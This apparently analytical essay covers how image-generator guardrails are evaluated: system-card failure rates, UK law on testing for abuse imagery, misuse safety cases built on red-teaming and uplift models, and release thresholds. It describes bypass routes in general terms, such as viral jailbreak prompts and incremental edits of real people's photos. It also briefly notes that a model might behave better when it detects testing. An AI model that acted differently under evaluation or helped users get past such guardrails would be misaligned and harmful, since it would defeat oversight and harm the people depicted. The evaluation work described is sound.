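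The table shows Sunburst's results in six of the nine policy areas. The last column, calculated from the two before it, covers only the cases without a safe picture and gives the share of them in which the user would have seen a forbidden one.

| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Share the checks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
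| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6.4% |
| All nine areas | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

A single pass mark for the overall rate would hide two weaknesses. For sexual content, only about one attempt in ten ended in a safe picture, so protection depended almost entirely on blocking, and an attacker who got around the checks would gain the most in this category. For wrongdoing, most attempts ended in a safe picture, but the checks missed more than a fifth of the rest.

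The card doesn't establish that fewer forbidden pictures now reach users. None of the differences from Images 2.0 on that measure was statistically significant, overall or in any policy area. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages for sexual content would all fit a set of 193. If so, the fall from 2.07% to 0.52% means one forbidden picture instead of four. The perfect score for extremism would fit a set of just 39 prompts, and by the rule of three, a true failure rate of up to about 8% could produce it. There was a clearer change in how often the models drew safe pictures, which rose slightly from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst.

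OpenAI warns in the card that more realistic images could make deepfakes of real people more convincing. But it counts compromising pictures of real people under "Other", along with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and requests based on images, so readers can't find the success rate for the harm at the centre of the ChatGPT and Grok cases. The card also gives no false positive rate and no results for repeated attempts, long editing sessions or different languages. Unlike the Images 2.0 card, it doesn't show how much each check contributed. OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to the fixed set of prompts and the configurations it tested.

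These gaps matter because editing is one of the product's main attractions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* quotes a customer who praises making a meaningful edit without losing the character or composition. A user could exploit the same ability to change a photograph of a real person in small steps that each look harmless. The release also added shared prompts, and the viral jailbreak spread through people passing a prompt around. The card has no separate test results for editing or shared prompts.

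One part of the card is a good example of how to test a whole product. An image generator can write text inside a picture, so OpenAI asked the models difficult biology and cybersecurity questions and had them draw their reasoning and final answers. Neither version reached the level OpenAI classes as high capability, but the company still applied its biology checks to every input and output.

OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced another change to the product on November 4. Users can now make short animations, so the output check has more than a single still picture to inspect. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that version. People now make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. If one request in 100,000 resembled those in the September test, a 1.09% failure rate would mean that users saw about 440 forbidden pictures a week.

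Reuters' tests of Grok in January produced a far higher rate, but the two tests are not comparable because Reuters wrote its own prompts and used its own definition of a sexualized image. For a fair comparison, OpenAI and Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, would have to run the same prompts and report results for pictures of real people separately.

### Testing for images that are illegal to make

In the UK, a tester who proves that a guardrail against child sexual abuse material has failed may commit an offence. Creating, possessing or distributing such material is a crime even when AI made the image, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing for such images, for extreme pornography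 and for intimate images made without consent. Developers could not tell when their guardrails failed or whether a fix had worked.

As a partial substitute, testers can use a harmless combination of concepts in place of the illegal one, as Creţu and colleagues did. A company can also test the classifier that detects abuse images without asking a generator to make new ones. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier of this kind, with sections on offline tests, online tests, tests by partners and performance across demographic groups. But neither method shows whether a finished image generator would produce the illegal picture if a user kept asking.

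In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and charities to test directly whether AI models can generate child abuse images. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove such images from the internet, as a possible tester. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), the government planned to bring together a group of experts to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal material and support the researchers' wellbeing. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records an assurance to the House of Lords that authorised testers would have to meet rigorous conditions.

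The change is now law, but it does not by itself authorise anyone to test. The Crime and Policing Act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, and only certain provisions came into force on June 29, according to the law firm DWF's briefing, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The government's factsheet describes the testing defence as a power for the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to test. Without regulations covering its work, a developer that ran tests could still face prosecution. The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing an AI tool built to produce abuse images, but that offence is still marked as not in force in the Act itself (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026).

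The regulations should let testers keep their prompts and results, or nobody could repeat a test after a patch. The UK government says an earlier version of the power expressly covered retaining information. Ministers should also not overstate what testing can achieve. PublicTechnology's article says testing will ensure AI systems are "incapable of producing" abuse material, but no test can prove that.

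### From test results to a release decision

A company needs to decide what failure rate is acceptable before it can use a test result, such as 1%, to decide whether to launch. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out a process that starts with that decision. The developer states what its guardrails must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then lists the guardrails it will use. It gathers evidence that they work, which outsiders either collect or check. It also plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken a guardrail that was strong at launch. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and explains why.

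AISI's list of guardrails includes measures that keep the other guardrails effective over time. The assessment should therefore cover a company's patching process, and a company that can't show it fixes bypasses quickly should need stronger protection at launch.

The written justification at the end of this process can be a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it can't do the dangerous thing. Once a model can, the developer has to argue that its guardrails reduce the risk enough.

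*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might make the second argument. Experts first write harmful requests that represent the steps of a particular kind of attack. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without guardrails) and records how many requests each red-teamer gets the model to fulfil over time.

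Account bans would interrupt this test constantly, so the developer measures their effect separately. The main red team keeps its accounts, but each time the system would have banned a tester, the developer adds time to that tester's total. A second red team determines how much time to add by timing how long it takes to get round the identity checks on new accounts.

The result is an estimate of how much extra work the guardrails create. Clymer and colleagues turn this into an estimate of risk using an "uplift model", which compares the risk with the AI assistant on sale to the risk without it. The calculation depends on how long an attack takes and how long people are willing to spend on it. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 novices a year consider an attack, and each one who completes the work has a 1% chance of succeeding.

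| Situation | Weeks of work needed | Novices willing to do it | Expected successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 50 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Assistant without guardrails | 10 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Assistant with guardrails | 35 | 5 | 0.05 |

Releasing the assistant would add 0.18 successful attacks a year without guardrails and 0.03 with them. If the developer had set a limit of 0.04 before testing, it could release the assistant with guardrails. If a new jailbreak then cut the work to 20 weeks, which ten novices were willing to do, the added risk would rise to 0.08, and the developer would have to strengthen the guardrails or restrict access.

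Clymer and colleagues would have a developer act when it expects the risk to reach the limit, not after its estimate has crossed it. Their hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming after launch and watches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. They assume, as an arbitrary example, that noticing and correcting a problem takes a month. The safety case therefore has to show that risk would stay below the limit for at least that long, even if the guardrails suddenly stopped working.

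This method's main advantage over a success rate is that it ends in a decision. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that fixed thresholds also make such decisions transparent. But the method relies heavily on expert judgement about how attackers behave. In the example, if seven novices were willing to work for 35 weeks instead of five, the added risk would be 0.05 and the same product would fail. The developer should publish the result for a range of assumptions so readers can see whether a small change would reverse the decision.

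The safety case also assumes that red-teamers are more competent than real novices on average, that the test requests are representative of real ones, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. The first assumption is fairly easy to meet with professional testers. The last is the hardest to check, because a model might behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

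Clymer and colleagues designed the example for attackers who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The example needs a different risk model to cover someone who wants one sexualized picture of a classmate and gives up after ten minutes. For that model, the company would estimate how many people will ask, how many times each will try and how often a try succeeds.

### An invented release rule

Suppose a company is about to release a photo editor and wants to prevent sexualized edits of real people. Before testing, it writes down two limits. The editor may produce a forbidden picture in at most four of 1,000 attempts with new wordings, which would make a true rate above 1% unlikely. It may block at most 40 (2%) of 2,000 harmless requests, such as retouching a swimwear catalogue or a medical photograph. The editor has to pass both tests before launch and again after every change to the guardrails.

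| Test | Forbidden pictures in 1,000 attempts | Harmless requests blocked, out of 2,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 31 | 22 | Delay and patch |
| After the first patch | 3 | 96 | Delay, because it blocks too much |
| After a more precise patch | 4 | 34 | Begin a gradual release |
| After loosening a filter in response to complaints | 12 | 15 | Restore the previous filter |

Without a limit on false positives, the company would have launched after the first patch and blocked nearly 5% of harmless requests. Users would have complained, and the company might then have loosened the filter quickly. The last row shows why loosening a filter needs a retest as much as patching it does. A company naturally checks for new bypasses after an attack, but it may treat a change that pleases customers as an ordinary product improvement. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to retest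 Fable 5's biology classifier after narrowing it in August 2026.

The company should apply the limits separately to each way of using the product. If the editor has a website, an app and a version for other businesses, a good average across all three could hide a failure in any of them, like the one in Grok's app. The attempts should include long editing sessions and every language in which the company sells the product. Testers should also rerun the old prompts after each change, but count those results separately.

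The company must also restrict how often it can retest an editor without making a real improvement. An editor with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would have about a 3% chance of passing the first limit by luck. If the company tested it five times with fresh prompts and kept the best result, the chance would be about 14%. Publishing every result, including failures, would make repeated tests harder to hide.

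If no threshold satisfies both limits, the company will have to improve the classifier, restrict editing to pictures without people, or leave the feature out. It should not quietly raise one of the limits, since it fixed them in advance to keep the launch date from influencing them.

### Cost, over-blocking and training to the test

The full list of tests grows quickly. Four ways of using a product, eight languages, nine kinds of harm and three lengths of conversation make 864 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 259,200 attempts. Grading the pictures would be a bigger obstacle than generating them. At six seconds per picture, the fastest time OpenAI gives for Images 2.6, 100 copies of the system running at once could make one picture for each attempt in under five hours. A person who spent ten seconds on each picture would need 720 hours to grade them all.

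Automatic grading would remove most of that work. A company can also test a random sample of combinations, then focus on those that fail. Small developers could start with plain requests and public jailbreaks, which cost little and would have exposed Grok's worst failures. Cost is therefore a good reason not to test every combination at full strength, but a poor reason to leave out a whole type of test.

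Wider testing could also lead to more over-blocking, because each new failure gives the company a reason to tighten a filter. A limit on false positives helps only if the harmless requests in the test are realistic. Nurses, art teachers and lingerie retailers have legitimate reasons to send pictures that resemble forbidden ones. The company should ask these users to contribute examples and set a separate limit for each group.

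Training to the test is harder to prevent. When testers report a prompt that got past a guardrail and explain why, the company can fix the fault, but it can also train the product on that prompt until it passes. Outside testers therefore need a steady supply of new prompts, and should compare results on old and new ones after each patch. If the success rate of attacks fell from 10% to 1% on the old prompts but only to 8% on new ones of similar difficulty, most of the apparent improvement would come from training to the test.

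To check whether this list covers the right things, companies could classify every serious bypass found in the six months after a launch and have an outside reviewer record whether a test on the list would probably have caught it. If most bypasses involved long conversations and hardly any involved a change of language, testers should shift effort from language changes to long conversations. If most fell outside the list, releasing more slowly and repairing bypasses faster would help more than adding tests.
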